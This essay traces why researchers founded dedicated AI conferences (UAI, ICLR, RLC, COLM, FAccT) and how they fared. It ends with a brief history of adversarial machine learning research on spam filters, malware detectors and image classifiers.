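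Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory who spoke at the first workshop, recalled a more dramatic origin in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*. He wrote that about 1984, people at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) voted that probability was irrelevant to AI, and a protest group formed. He was writing from memory about two decades later. He also places the 1985 workshop at the AAAI meeting, whereas Horvitz remembers it alongside IJCAI, the international AI conference. When a blogger repeated the story in *Funny AI history fact*, a 2007 comment signed by Tod Levitt, an early organiser, said that John Lemmer and Peter Cheeseman had spun the workshop out of AAAI, and did not mention a vote.

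The main conferences did publish some work by the probabilist minority. In the year of the first workshop, IJCAI published Cheeseman (1985), *In Defense of Probability*, whose main claim was that AI needed no other method for handling uncertainty. AAAI published some of Pearl's work and also sponsored the workshop, as the call for the third meeting shows (Levitt, 1986, *AAAI Workshop on Uncertainty in AI, 1987*). So the probabilists were unpopular but not excluded. None of the participants says how many papers were rejected, which would be the best evidence of unfair reviewing.

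### What the workshop allowed

At the 1985 meeting, Pearl drew networks on a blackboard and speculated that people think with something similar. Horvitz recalls that Pearl had so much to say that he filled the gaps with gestures, and that discussions continued throughout the meeting and at a pool party at Pearl's house. A sceptical reviewer would probably have disliked a written version of the talk, but it started a conversation among people who already cared about the problem.

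However, not all the participants thought probability was the right way to handle uncertainty. The 1985 programme in ML Anthology, an online archive of machine learning papers, includes a paper by Cheeseman comparing probabilistic with fuzzy reasoning and one by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, giving "a negative view" of whether probability was sufficient. Zadeh later sat on the programme committee with Pearl and Cheeseman. Parsons describes heated debates in the early years and a truce by the end of the 1980s. The participants agreed that AI had to deal with uncertainty, so they could skip that argument and debate the more technical question of how to do it.

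In *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the 1988 workshop, Levitt noted that researchers with rival theories were presenting their work in influence diagrams, a kind of network that includes decisions as well as uncertain facts. He thought this was notable because the diagrams came from the probabilists.

It is less clear that the reviewing was stricter. The organisers of the 1987 workshop promised careful review, preferred methods already demonstrated in real applications, and wanted a strong theoretical basis. Specialists could apply these demanding criteria better than an AAAI reviewer who thought the approach misguided. But in 1993 the committee accepted 56 of 125 submissions, or 45 percent, so the conference was not especially selective.

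The founders also stayed close to the field they were criticising. UAI became an independent non-profit society in 1988, but according to Levitt's later comment it still usually met just before the AAAI conference. In 1993, its 151 attendees all heard the same 29 talks after a morning of tutorials on one another's formalisms. Many European researchers preferred a separate conference on uncertainty, held in Europe every two years, so UAI did not bring together everyone working on the subject.

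### The methods spread but the conference stayed small

By 1993 many probabilists believed they had won. Parsons overheard them credit nine years of hard work, which they said had made probability efficient to compute with and expressive enough for any situation. He thought the two sides had merely agreed to respect each other. Regular attendees of a 151-person meeting could disagree about what their own field believed, which is a good reason to be careful with insiders' accounts of victory.

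Nilsson reports that Pearl, writing in 1993, also attributed the acceptance of networks in practical systems to researchers having turned them from diagrams into mathematically defined objects. At the 1988 workshop, David Heckerman and Horvitz demonstrated a product called Intellipath, a program for teaching pathology and helping with diagnosis that ran on a personal computer with an optical disk.

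Pearl received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for 2011. In a 2012 talk at UAI, Horvitz said that if the 1985 attendees were transported to a current AAAI or IJCAI meeting, they would think UAI had become much larger, and would essentially be right. He was speaking at a celebration of Pearl, but the point is fair, because by then researchers no longer needed a special meeting to publish a paper that used probability.

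UAI grew slowly. It accepted 230 papers in 2022 and 243 in 2023, according to Paper Copilot's venue overviews for those years. papers.cool's *UAI.2025* lists 229 for 2025, about four times as many as in 1993. NeurIPS accepted about 23 times as many papers as UAI in 2025.

UAI is still respected. The site *Conference Information* lists it as A*, the top grade, in the Australasian CORE ranking, but as B in the China Computer Federation's. A hiring committee's opinion of a UAI paper may therefore depend on which ranking it uses. According to UAI's call for papers, reviewers for 2026 judged papers on technical correctness, novelty, support for claims and clarity. Unlike NeurIPS, UAI did not list significance as a separate criterion, so an author may have less need to show that a result matters to the rest of AI.

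### Why Bengio and LeCun started ICLR

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two leading deep learning researchers, had two reasons for founding a conference. The first was that people who studied learned representations had "no common venue", according to *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013* (Bengio and LeCun, 2013), even though the subject mattered to research on vision, speech and language. A learned representation is the form into which a program converts raw data, such as the edges and shapes it finds in an image, and its quality strongly affects how well the program performs.

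The second reason was a complaint about reviewing. ICLR's *Publication Model*, the organisers' statement for the first meeting, called the existing system "highly biased against innovative ideas" and said it favoured small changes to established methods. Much of the wording came from *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, a pamphlet LeCun had written by 2009. The pamphlet gave the example of SIFT, David Lowe's method for recognising objects in images. Two leading computer vision conferences rejected early versions around 1997 and 1998, and a third attempt was accepted only as a poster. According to LeCun, the 2004 journal version became the most cited paper in all of engineering the following year.

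SIFT is a vivid example, but LeCun selected it and did not count the unusual papers that reviewers were right to reject. SIFT also has nothing to do with deep learning, so it is better evidence for changing how all conferences review papers than for founding a separate conference on one subject. LeCun himself had argued for multiple publishing entities inside the parent field, at a discussion recorded in *Future Publication Models @ NIPS* (NIPS was the old name of NeurIPS).

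Other people with similar complaints changed an existing conference instead of founding a new one. In 2012 the organisers of ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining, reported uneven reviews, heavy workloads and a lost sense of community. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012) set out their solution, a journal track that accepted papers all year and let authors revise them. This addressed the second of Bengio and LeCun's problems but not the first.

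LeCun had also anticipated the worry about insularity. He wrote that if his system led to isolated groups of authors citing one another, that was "precisely how new fields are created". New fields do start this way, but so do groups that never persuade anyone else, and LeCun himself made it a condition that the group grow beyond a certain size.

### The open review model, step by step

The first ICLR took place in Scottsdale, Arizona, in May 2013, alongside AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. LeCun wanted to separate dissemination from evaluation, so that a slow or mistaken reviewer could no longer keep a paper from readers. ICLR described the procedure as follows:

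1. Authors posted the paper on arXiv, a public repository, and sent the organisers a link.
2. The programme committee chose anonymous reviewers. Anyone else could ask the chairs for permission to become one.
3. The organisers published the reviews without the reviewers' names. Anyone could add a comment, but only under their real name.
4. Authors replied in public and revised the paper as often as they liked.
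5. On a fixed date, the committee weighed the papers, reviews and comments, and chose which papers to present as talks or posters.
6. The best 25 to 50 percent of the accepted papers got talks, and the organisers arranged for a machine learning journal to publish revised versions of selected papers.
7. The rest counted as non-archival.

The last step made the new conference less risky for students, who could get reviews and an audience and still send the paper to a better-known venue. ICLR also had a lightly reviewed workshop track for papers of two or three pages, which continued the tradition of the earlier Snowbird Learning Workshop. The founders therefore had an existing community to build on, as the cryptographers did in 1982.

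The main objection was that reviewers knew who the authors were. Critics expected this to favour famous people and institutions. LeCun conceded that this was the biggest problem with his proposal, but replied that physicists and mathematicians still noticed good papers by unknown authors on arXiv. This is weak evidence, because it leaves out any good papers that went unnoticed.

Soergel, Saunders and McCallum were more cautious in *Open Scholarship and Peer Review* (2013). They had built OpenReview, the website used for reviewing at the first ICLR, and they listed fears that openness would bring retaliation for negative reviews and bias by gender or institution. As a compromise, they suggested making papers and reviews public immediately but hiding authors' names until the decision. ICLR has used a similar arrangement since 2018, with authors' names hidden during review.

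Open reviewing did not stop reviewers from missing important work. Tomas Mikolov has recalled that the first ICLR rejected his paper on word2vec, a way of representing words as lists of numbers, from its main programme. The rejection did not delay readers' access to the paper, which appeared in the workshop track and became one of the most cited in language processing.

### From a deep learning meeting to a general conference

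In 2016 people still informally called ICLR "the deep learning conference", according to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016). As deep learning came to make up most of machine learning, ICLR became a general conference like NeurIPS and ICML. It received about 11,600 submissions for 2025 and accepted about 3,700, or 32 percent. For 2026 it received roughly 19,000 and accepted somewhat more than a quarter.

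ICLR also influenced how its parent field reviews papers. NeurIPS and ICML now run their reviewing on OpenReview, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. ICLR let OpenReview's developers test the software on a whole conference, which an established conference with thousands of authors would have been less likely to do, though the software might have spread anyway.

The founders continued to complain about reviewing after they succeeded. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio described moving from one conference deadline to the next roughly every two months, including ICLR's. He estimated that PhD students finish with at least 50 percent more papers than they did 20 or 30 years earlier. Founders who want to escape hurried reviewing can expect a new conference to help only while it is small.

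### Did leaving cause the success?

The order of events counts against giving ICLR most of the credit for deep learning's acceptance. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in ImageNet, a competition to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 percent of the images, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. This result showed even people who doubted neural networks that the method worked. The paper describing it did more than any other to win over mainstream researchers, and it appeared at NIPS, a mainstream conference, that December, five months before the first ICLR.

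Bengio and LeCun decided to found ICLR in 2012, before deep learning had become a crowded field, so they were not simply reacting to its growth. The conference probably helped newcomers by giving them quick feedback and a place to meet. But companies and universities would have wanted people who could build deep networks even without ICLR.

UAI allows a different check because supporters of rival theories attended the same meeting. The 1985 programme included Zadeh's fuzzy logic and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions as well as Pearl's networks, and supporters of the first two continued to present there. They had the same access to the workshop and its proceedings as the probabilists, so the venue can't explain why mainly the probabilists' methods became central to AI. The networks' technical advantages are a better explanation, although the probabilists may also have been more numerous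 or better at persuading their colleagues.

The meetings could still be useful. Pearl's group needed several years to turn chalk drawings into efficient algorithms, and a yearly audience that took the problem seriously probably helped a lot during that time. Deep learning needed less of that support by 2013. A separate meeting seems most valuable after an idea looks promising and before it visibly works, but it can't guarantee that the idea will ever work.

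A field's ideas can also fare differently from its conference. Probabilistic methods spread through AI while UAI stayed at a few hundred papers. ICLR grew enormously, but partly because it stopped being a conference for one subfield, so it no longer offers deep learning researchers the small gathering of like-minded people its founders wanted.

### Two new conferences in 2024

Researchers have since founded another dedicated conference, the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), which first met in Amherst, Massachusetts, in August 2024. It covers how programs learn from rewards by trial and error, a subject that already had a large presence at the three mainstream conferences. The founders wanted a more focused setting, and they ask reviewers to put rigorous methods ahead of a result's perceived importance. The complaint behind this rule resembles LeCun's, since reviewers who guess what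 will matter tend to favour what is already popular. RLC accepted a little over 100 papers in its first year, making it about half the size of UAI.

The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) followed in Philadelphia that October. Its founders wanted to bring together people from different disciplines who build, study and criticise language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their motive was closer to Bengio and LeCun's first reason, because such work had been spread over machine learning and language processing conferences. COLM accepted about 300 of roughly 1,000 submissions in 2024 and a little over 400 papers in 2025. It was larger than UAI from the start. But language models were already the busiest subject in AI when COLM began, so its growth is poor evidence of what a new conference could do for a subject that the mainstream neglects.

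## Fairness: from a NeurIPS workshop to the FAccT conference

Unlike the founders of UAI or ICLR, algorithmic fairness researchers founded a conference because much of the research they wanted to hear was legal, philosophical or sociological, and few reviewers at a machine learning conference could judge it. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) grew from 17 papers in 2018 to 325 in 2026. FAccT researchers have also studied their conference more closely than most researchers study theirs, especially its insularity and dependence on company money.

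### A workshop that kept changing hosts

Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt started the workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NeurIPS in 2014. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) lists its later meetings at ICML in 2015 and 2018 and at KDD, a data mining conference, in 2017. The 2018 workshop came after the first independent conference, so the organisers broke with machine learning gradually.

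That first conference met at New York University's law school on February 23 and 24, 2018. According to FAccT's press release, it had more than 450 attendees, with 17 papers and six tutorials chosen by a committee of 46. The organisers also drew on workshops about recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. There were about 26 attendees for each paper, so the interest in fairness clearly existed before the conference, which may have helped to sustain it.

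The conference joined the ACM in 2019. The organisers called it FAT* until early 2020, when they renamed it FAccT to make the conference more inclusive. The figures below for 2024 and later come from the programme chairs' reports, FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026).

| Year | Place | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York | No figure | 17 | No figure |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | About 175 | 24.1% |
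| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | Montréal | 985 | 325 | 33.0% |

FAccT is now larger than UAI, which is more than 30 years older. FAccT's acceptance rate has also risen as it has grown, whereas the big security conferences have mostly kept theirs down. FAccT's chairs attribute the rise to better papers and, in 2026, to a new round of revisions.

### Why machine learning reviewers were not enough

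Machine learning conferences had accepted some fairness research. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) mapped the citations to and from FAccT papers. The most cited paper in the cluster on fairness and machine learning was one that Hardt and colleagues had published at NeurIPS in 2016. The most cited paper on bias in word embeddings also appeared at NeurIPS that year. Both papers offered mathematical definitions and algorithms, which NeurIPS reviewers are used to judging.

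But mathematics could not settle the field's main argument. Suppose a program flags defendants who are likely to reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and the program flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In group B, 20 of 100 will reoffend, and it flags 20, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 percent of the flags are right and the program finds 80 percent of the reoffenders. However, it wrongly flags 20 percent of the people in group A who will not reoffend (10 of 50), and only 5 percent of those in group B (4 of 80).

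This is not a flaw in one program. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of flags that are right, and t the share of reoffenders who get a flag. The share of non-reoffenders who get a flag is then

f = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a program flags people it predicts will have some outcome, and that outcome is more common in one group than in another. If the program has the same true positive rate for both groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each, then its false positive rates must differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2016. Benthall concluded in *Critical reflections on FAT 2018* that choosing between definitions of fairness is a political question with no compelling scientific answer. A reviewer who knows only machine learning can check little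 beyond the mathematics. A lawyer can say which kind of error anti-discrimination law forbids, and a philosopher can say why it matters.

The organisers built the conference around this need. According to Benthall, many of the committee chairs in 2018 were law professors. In its strategic plan, FAccT (2019) aimed to be a "home" for both computer scientists and people from the other disciplines the subject needs. Under the current bylaws, FAccT (2023), the programme chairs are to organise reviewing in a way that respects disciplinary expertise. These statements of purpose date from after the founding, and the 2018 press release refers more generally to an exchange between disciplines. Still, they fit the early choice of a law school and a mixed committee.

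The strategic plan also includes the goal "avoid being an island", which means keeping the rest of computer science engaged with FAccT's work, so the founders knew about the risk of insularity from the beginning. But in the same plan they excluded work on "purely hypothetical" problems and asked that problems be realistic over the near term, which would have left out much of the AI safety research of the time.

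### How FAccT matches papers with disciplines

In 2020 the organisers added tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities to the existing computer science track, as Shin (2020), who attended, reported in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*. More recently they have used six "focus areas" that cut across disciplines. Authors and reviewers choose the areas that fit them.

In 2026 the chairs assigned 933 papers to reviewers using these areas and the reviewers' bids and earlier publications. Three anonymous reviewers and an area chair handled each paper, and authors had three days to reply to the reviews. The area chairs accepted 109 papers and invited revisions of 304 others. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise, with an extra page and a cover letter explaining the changes. The same reviewers read the new versions, 216 of which (71 percent) were accepted. Two-thirds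 of the 2026 programme thus came through the revision round, which resembles how journals in law and the social sciences often work.

FAccT's programme chairs can consider the mix of disciplines when they make the final selection, according to the conference's FAQ. NeurIPS chairs have less reason to do this, because they do not promise a balanced programme. In 2025 the chairs also looked closely at 150 papers on which reviewers had no clear consensus.

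Papers are not always matched with the right reviewers. More than half of the papers submitted in 2025 carried the "evaluations and evaluation practices" label, so the label did little to help match them. The chairs also had to write guides because reviewing with rebuttals and area chairs is unfamiliar in many of the disciplines they hope to attract. Legal scholars who submit to FAccT may avoid machine learning reviewers, but they still have to follow a computer science timetable.

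In the survey by Laufer and colleagues, members were happier with the mixture of disciplines than with its effect on reviewing. The 58 people who rated how far FAccT had exposed them to ideas from other fields gave an average of 3.95 out of 5. The 55 who rated how the variety of reviewers had affected the quality of reviews gave an average of 3.11. Several wanted separate pools of reviewers for each kind of expertise. One objected that members of each discipline would then judge only one another's work. This is a drawback because an empirical claim in a legal paper may need a statistician to check it.

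Law has remained a small part of the programme. Laufer and colleagues classed 9.9 percent of papers from 2018 to 2021 as law. In 2026 authors listed law and policy as the main area of 30 of the 325 accepted papers, or about 9 percent, compared with 115 for evaluation. The two law counts use different categories, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that lawyers have arrived in large numbers.

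### Letting scholars publish elsewhere

Legal scholars and sociologists usually need journal articles, so FAccT lets authors choose a non-archival option. These papers go through the same review and are presented at the meeting, but the proceedings include only their titles, author lists and abstracts, according to FAccT's *Non-Archival Papers*.

Use of this option seems to have fallen. Of the 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 that Laufer and colleagues collected, 38 (17 percent) were non-archival abstracts. In 2025, only 11 of 218 accepted papers (5 percent) were published just as abstracts. Perhaps a FAccT paper now counts for more in other disciplines, or perhaps fewer people who need journal articles are submitting. These figures alone don't show which explanation is right, but the second would be worse for a conference meant to include everyone.

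### CRAFT: critique as part of the programme

In 2020 the organisers also introduced CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency), whose sessions can be panels, workshops or debates and don't require a paper. Shin traces the idea to a NeurIPS 2018 workshop on correcting trends in machine learning, so the organisers were adapting a format for criticising machine learning to criticise their own field.

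The first call brought 52 proposals. According to CRAFT's organisers, 20 included people from universities and 18 included people from companies, but only six included advocacy groups. At the meeting in Barcelona, one panel discussed when researchers should refuse to build a system, and another discussed disabled people, whose conditions vary so much that it is hard to collect representative data. Shin valued these sessions partly because the ordinary talks lasted only eight minutes and left little room for exchange between disciplines.

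Critics have complained that CRAFT keeps activists at the edge of the conference. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) asked the organisers to fold CRAFT into the main programme and hold explicit debates. They pointed to Resistance AI, a 2020 NeurIPS workshop that accepted poems, comics and sound art as well as papers. In this case, a mainstream conference had made room for something more radical than the dedicated one usually did.

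CRAFT still exists and sometimes affects how members discuss the conference. At a session in June 2025, six participants wrote 33 statements about what FAccT was and should be. Dudy and colleagues then put the statements online, where others could vote on them and add their own. By August, 128 people had cast about 4,500 votes. Most agreed that FAccT did well at offering varied formats. Many felt unable to say whether the organisers had acted on requests from earlier years.

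### Theorists, ethicists and economists meet elsewhere

FAccT never brought the whole field together. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which covered many of the same questions, first met in New Orleans in February 2018, the same month as FAccT. It met alongside the general AAAI conference, and its organisers tied it more closely to the parent field.

In 2020, theoretical computer scientists started the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) for mathematical research on computing and society. Theorists have some reason to want a separate venue, because a long proof about privacy or fairness needs readers who will check it line by line, and a mixed audience can't get much from it in eight minutes. One respondent to the survey by Laufer and colleagues complained of "true disdain towards engineers" at FAccT, while others thought the conference was still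 too technical.

But some theorists stayed involved in FAccT. Cynthia Dwork and Jon Kleinberg, two leading figures in the mathematics of fairness, were still on its steering committee in 2023. FORC resembles the cryptographers' own conference in this respect.

EAAMO, the Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization, followed in 2021. It grew out of Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research initiative with roots in economics and algorithms that studies how to allocate things like housing or school places. The *Accepted Papers* list for EAAMO's fifth meeting includes non-archival work on topics ranging from bias in stories written by language models to weak AI safety regulation.

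Dividing the field among three or four small conferences means that each needs its own committee, sponsors and reviewers, and FAccT is already short of reviewers. Its 2026 chairs recruited 640, down from almost 700 the year before, while submissions rose by a fifth. But researchers whose paper is rejected by one conference can submit it to another, as security researchers can.

### What the field found when it studied itself

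*Four Years of FAccT* is the broadest of these self-studies. Laufer and colleagues read and classified all 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, used software to find recurring topics, analysed citations and sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 people (6.5 percent) replied, so the survey is more useful for identifying complaints than for estimating how common they are.

The classification of papers is stronger evidence. Fairness was a topic in 69 percent of the papers, and transparency and accountability were each a topic in 26 percent. Most fairness papers looked at unequal outcomes between social groups, and few considered whether a procedure was fair. Work on accountability mostly proposed audits and industry standards, with little on how governments could enforce rules. However, legal, ethical and social science papers became more common over the four years,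 so the programme was broadening.

Some respondents called FAccT an echo chamber that did not engage enough with people whom algorithms had harmed. Others worried that a separate conference might harm computer science by drawing people who care about values away from the main technical meetings. This is a serious objection to any dedicated venue. NeurIPS would get worse, for example, if the researchers who would raise ethical concerns about its papers were all reviewing for FAccT instead. The study did not measure whether this had happened.

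The political range was narrow. Of the 54 respondents who described their views, 67 percent chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The authors described themselves as liberal, progressive or left-wing, and saw this as a limitation of their own team too. People with other views may have ignored the questionnaire, but a conference that hopes to influence law across political changes could benefit from including them.

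In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues analysed 128 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that 84 percent relied only on participants or data from Western countries, and 63 percent only on the United States. The title uses psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Laufer and colleagues found 75 papers based on ready-made datasets, and the two most popular datasets were American, one on incomes and the other on criminal defendants.

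These findings are awkward for a conference whose 2019 plan promised diversity "across globe". Many fairness questions depend on local categories. For example, a test for racial bias designed around American law is little use for detecting caste bias in India. FAccT has since met in Seoul and Rio de Janeiro as well as in North America and Europe, and it offers travel grants, but members still saw a US and Western tilt in Dudy and colleagues' 2025 poll. Seventy-one percent supported local meetups for people who can't get visas, and nobody voted against them. The poll reached only about 6.5 percent of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, and the organisers could not tell how representative the respondents were.

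### A company's audit and the money behind the conference

Young and colleagues made the sharpest criticism of FAccT by examining a single paper from 2021. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University had audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play games and comparing their results with those of successful employees. The audit found that the software met the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under this rule, if 50 percent of men pass a test, at least 40 percent of women should pass.

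Pymetrics had paid for the audit and agreed its scope with the researchers. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited". The authors disclosed the funding and the limits of the audit in the published paper. However, reviewing was anonymous, so the reviewers probably did not know who had written the paper or paid for the audit.

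Young and colleagues argued that peer review had in effect certified a company's own account of its product. They compared this with medical research, where many studies have found that industry funding is associated with results that favour the sponsor. They did not test for this association in FAccT papers, so the case shows that a serious conflict of interest can get through review, but not how often it does. They also disclosed that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor. A defender of the audit could reply that outsiders rarely see a company's source code without its cooperation, and that a limited audit is better than none.

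FAccT began requiring more detailed disclosures in 2022. Its instructions now require accepted papers to name their funders and state what part each funder played in the study's design, data, analysis and writing. This helps readers more than reviewers, because the rules for the 2027 meeting still tell authors to leave competing interests out of the version they submit (FAccT, 2026). Reviewers could therefore assess another paper like the Pymetrics one without knowing who had paid for it.

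Sponsorship of the conference itself is a larger and harder problem. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) published the accounts for 2022. The meeting cost $786,500, including a fee of $110,000 to the ACM. Registration brought in $187,000 and sponsors gave $365,000, of which 71 percent came from companies. Travel support and accessibility grants cost $190,000, more than the registration income. The conference thus relied largely on company money to include students and activists, some of whom had come to criticise those companies.

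The steering committee can vote on sponsors, and for 2022 it turned down Google and Meta. It accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt suspected that members tended to reject companies that had recently been in the news, although other companies were similar in many ways. Of the committee's 72 members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas worked there himself, and the review says that he had a conflict of interest.

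The committee changed the bylaws in October 2023 after a vote on sponsorship. The executive committee may no longer appoint a second member from industry, or two people from the same institution. Steering committee members must disclose their funding. The organisers must publish what each sponsor gives and should aim to get no more than 20 percent of sponsorship from any one source. That limit is mild, since the four largest sponsors in 2022 each gave 20.5 percent. The rules set no ceiling on total corporate sponsorship, although the review had recommended a quota.

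Members don't agree on how much further to go. They would like less company money but do not want to exclude the people it pays for. In the 2025 poll, they were divided over industry's role, but 72 percent disagreed with a proposal to cut reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, and 3 percent agreed.

According to Barocas and Hildebrandt, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language processing conferences, adapted its own sponsorship policy directly from FAccT's. This is unusually clear evidence of FAccT's influence, because it shows where the rule came from.

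### The NeurIPS impact statements

The best-known change in the parent field came in 2020, when NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including ethical aspects and possible harm to society. Researchers doing abstract work could write that the requirement did not apply to them. NeurIPS also sent a small number of papers to ethics reviewers that year, and the programme chairs reported rejecting four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

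FAccT researchers and several other communities can claim some of the credit for this. In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues, writing for an ACM group of younger researchers, proposed that reviewers across computing should expect authors to discuss negative effects. Hecht later served on FAccT's steering committee. After NeurIPS announced its rule, a group that included researchers on AI governance and AI safety published a guide to writing the statements. Public anger about facial recognition and the misuse of personal data also put pressure on the whole of machine learning.

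In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the separate section for these statements and replaced it with a checklist, which asked among other things whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Researchers soon published studies of the statements at the dedicated venues. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 for a 2021 AIES paper and found that they varied greatly in how specific they were. Ashurst and colleagues published another analysis at FAccT the following year. Authors could easily write the required paragraph without changing their research, and few machine learning researchers had any training in predicting social effects.

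Ethics review lasted longer, and reviewers can still flag papers today. NeurIPS expanded it in 2021, when reviewers flagged a few hundred papers for specialists. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, one of the two ethics review chairs at NeurIPS that year, and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, one of its programme chairs, are both listed on FAccT's steering committee in the 2023 review. This overlap counts against the fear that a separate conference would draw all the ethically minded people away from the mainstream. It also suggests that the influence came through researchers who had standing in both communities and could write the rules from inside NeurIPS.

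Ethics review is still hard, even at FAccT. Reviewers flagged 45 papers in 2025, most often because a study of human subjects did not mention approval by an ethics committee. The chairs noted that practices differ between disciplines and countries.

Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation, has also changed mainstream conferences by working with their organisers, without founding its own conference. Dudy and colleagues describe how it helped NeurIPS and ICML revise their registration forms, protect participants' privacy and let authors change their names on old papers. These changes affect how the conferences treat people more than what they publish, but they are specific and lasting.

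Individual FAccT papers could also become influential without NeurIPS's backing. At the first conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Some of the companies responded by improving their software. Benthall noted that some attendees could not celebrate this, because a more accurate program may also be a better tool for surveillance. Buolamwini and Gebru's paper was the most cited in the cluster on bias in computer vision when Laufer and colleagues mapped the field's citations.

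### Jobs in companies, and the cuts

None of FAccT's self-studies counts how many authors previously worked on something else, so the evidence on recruitment is indirect and mixed. The conference had a committee of 46 in 2018, and by 2026 it had 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs. Of the 60 people who responded to Laufer and colleagues, 44 reported expertise in science or engineering and 23 in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some overlap. The conference was evidently attracting people from outside computing, but some respondents worried that associating with FAccT could be risky for a junior researcher.

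Technology companies were major employers in the field. Microsoft listed 17 accepted papers at the 2022 conference, along with a keynote, two tutorials and a CRAFT session. Sponsorship also gives companies some access to potential employees. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, the conference does not support recruitment events by sponsors, but sponsors who give at least $30,000 can see the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. Barocas and Hildebrandt thought this could steer careers towards companies and recommended a similar list for universities, governments and civil society. The current policy does not mention such a list.

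These jobs proved insecure. Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. FAccT published the paper in March 2021 and suspended Google's sponsorship that year. This is a good argument for an independent venue, although the conference could not protect Gebru's job.

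Wider cuts followed. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November, Twitter, which had given FAccT $10,000 that year, laid off almost all of its machine learning ethics team. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept other groups working on responsible AI. Later that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to other AI work.

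FAccT submissions rose despite the cuts, by 12 percent in 2025 and 21 percent in 2026. Universities and other employers may have made up for some of the loss, or interest in AI may simply have been growing everywhere, as it was at the security conferences. Either way, a student who entered the field in 2019 expecting a job on a corporate ethics team would have found fewer such jobs by graduation. FAccT could offer that student a publication and an audience, but it could not control corporate hiring.

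## Adversarial machine learning: one subject, two kinds of conference

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a machine learning system fail, and how to prevent it. Researchers have published on it at both security and machine learning conferences for more than a decade, so two groups of reviewers with different habits have judged the same kind of paper. Security reviewers tend to ask harder questions about a proposed defence, but nobody has shown that the defences they accept withstand attacks better.

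### From spam filters to photographs

The first targets were spam filters. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that spammers could get past a simple filter by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was suitable at all where somebody wants it to fail. Biggio and Roli, who recount this history in *Wild Patterns* (2017), had themselves worked on such attacks for years at the University of Cagliari.

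Researchers in adversarial machine learning met at both machine learning and security conferences from early on. NIPS hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007. AISec, a workshop on AI and security, began the following year at CCS, one of the four big security conferences. It was still held there in October 2025, when the ACM programme listed 24 papers for its 18th meeting. Unlike NeurIPS workshops, AISec publishes formal proceedings. Some early work also appeared at the main machine learning conferences, including a 2012 ICML paper by Biggio and colleagues on poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from.

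### One weakness, found twice

In 2013 two groups independently found a general way to fool complex systems, including neural networks. One was Biggio's group, which was responding to a result in computer security. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and their strongest attack on it worked for only 0.025 percent of the files. They suspected that the detector was too complex for an attacker to work backwards from its decisions. Biggio's group thought the attack had failed because it suited simpler detectors. They instead calculated and made the small changes to a file that would do most to make the detector classify it as harmless. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

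The other group, led by Christian Szegedy, worked on deep learning and had no attacker in mind. They wanted to know which features of a photograph a network relied on, so they looked for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel it. The changes were almost invisible, though the group had expected to see a different background or a distorted object. They presented the result at ICLR in 2014, and it attracted far more attention than the work on spam and malware had. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject posted to arXiv in the two years before they wrote.

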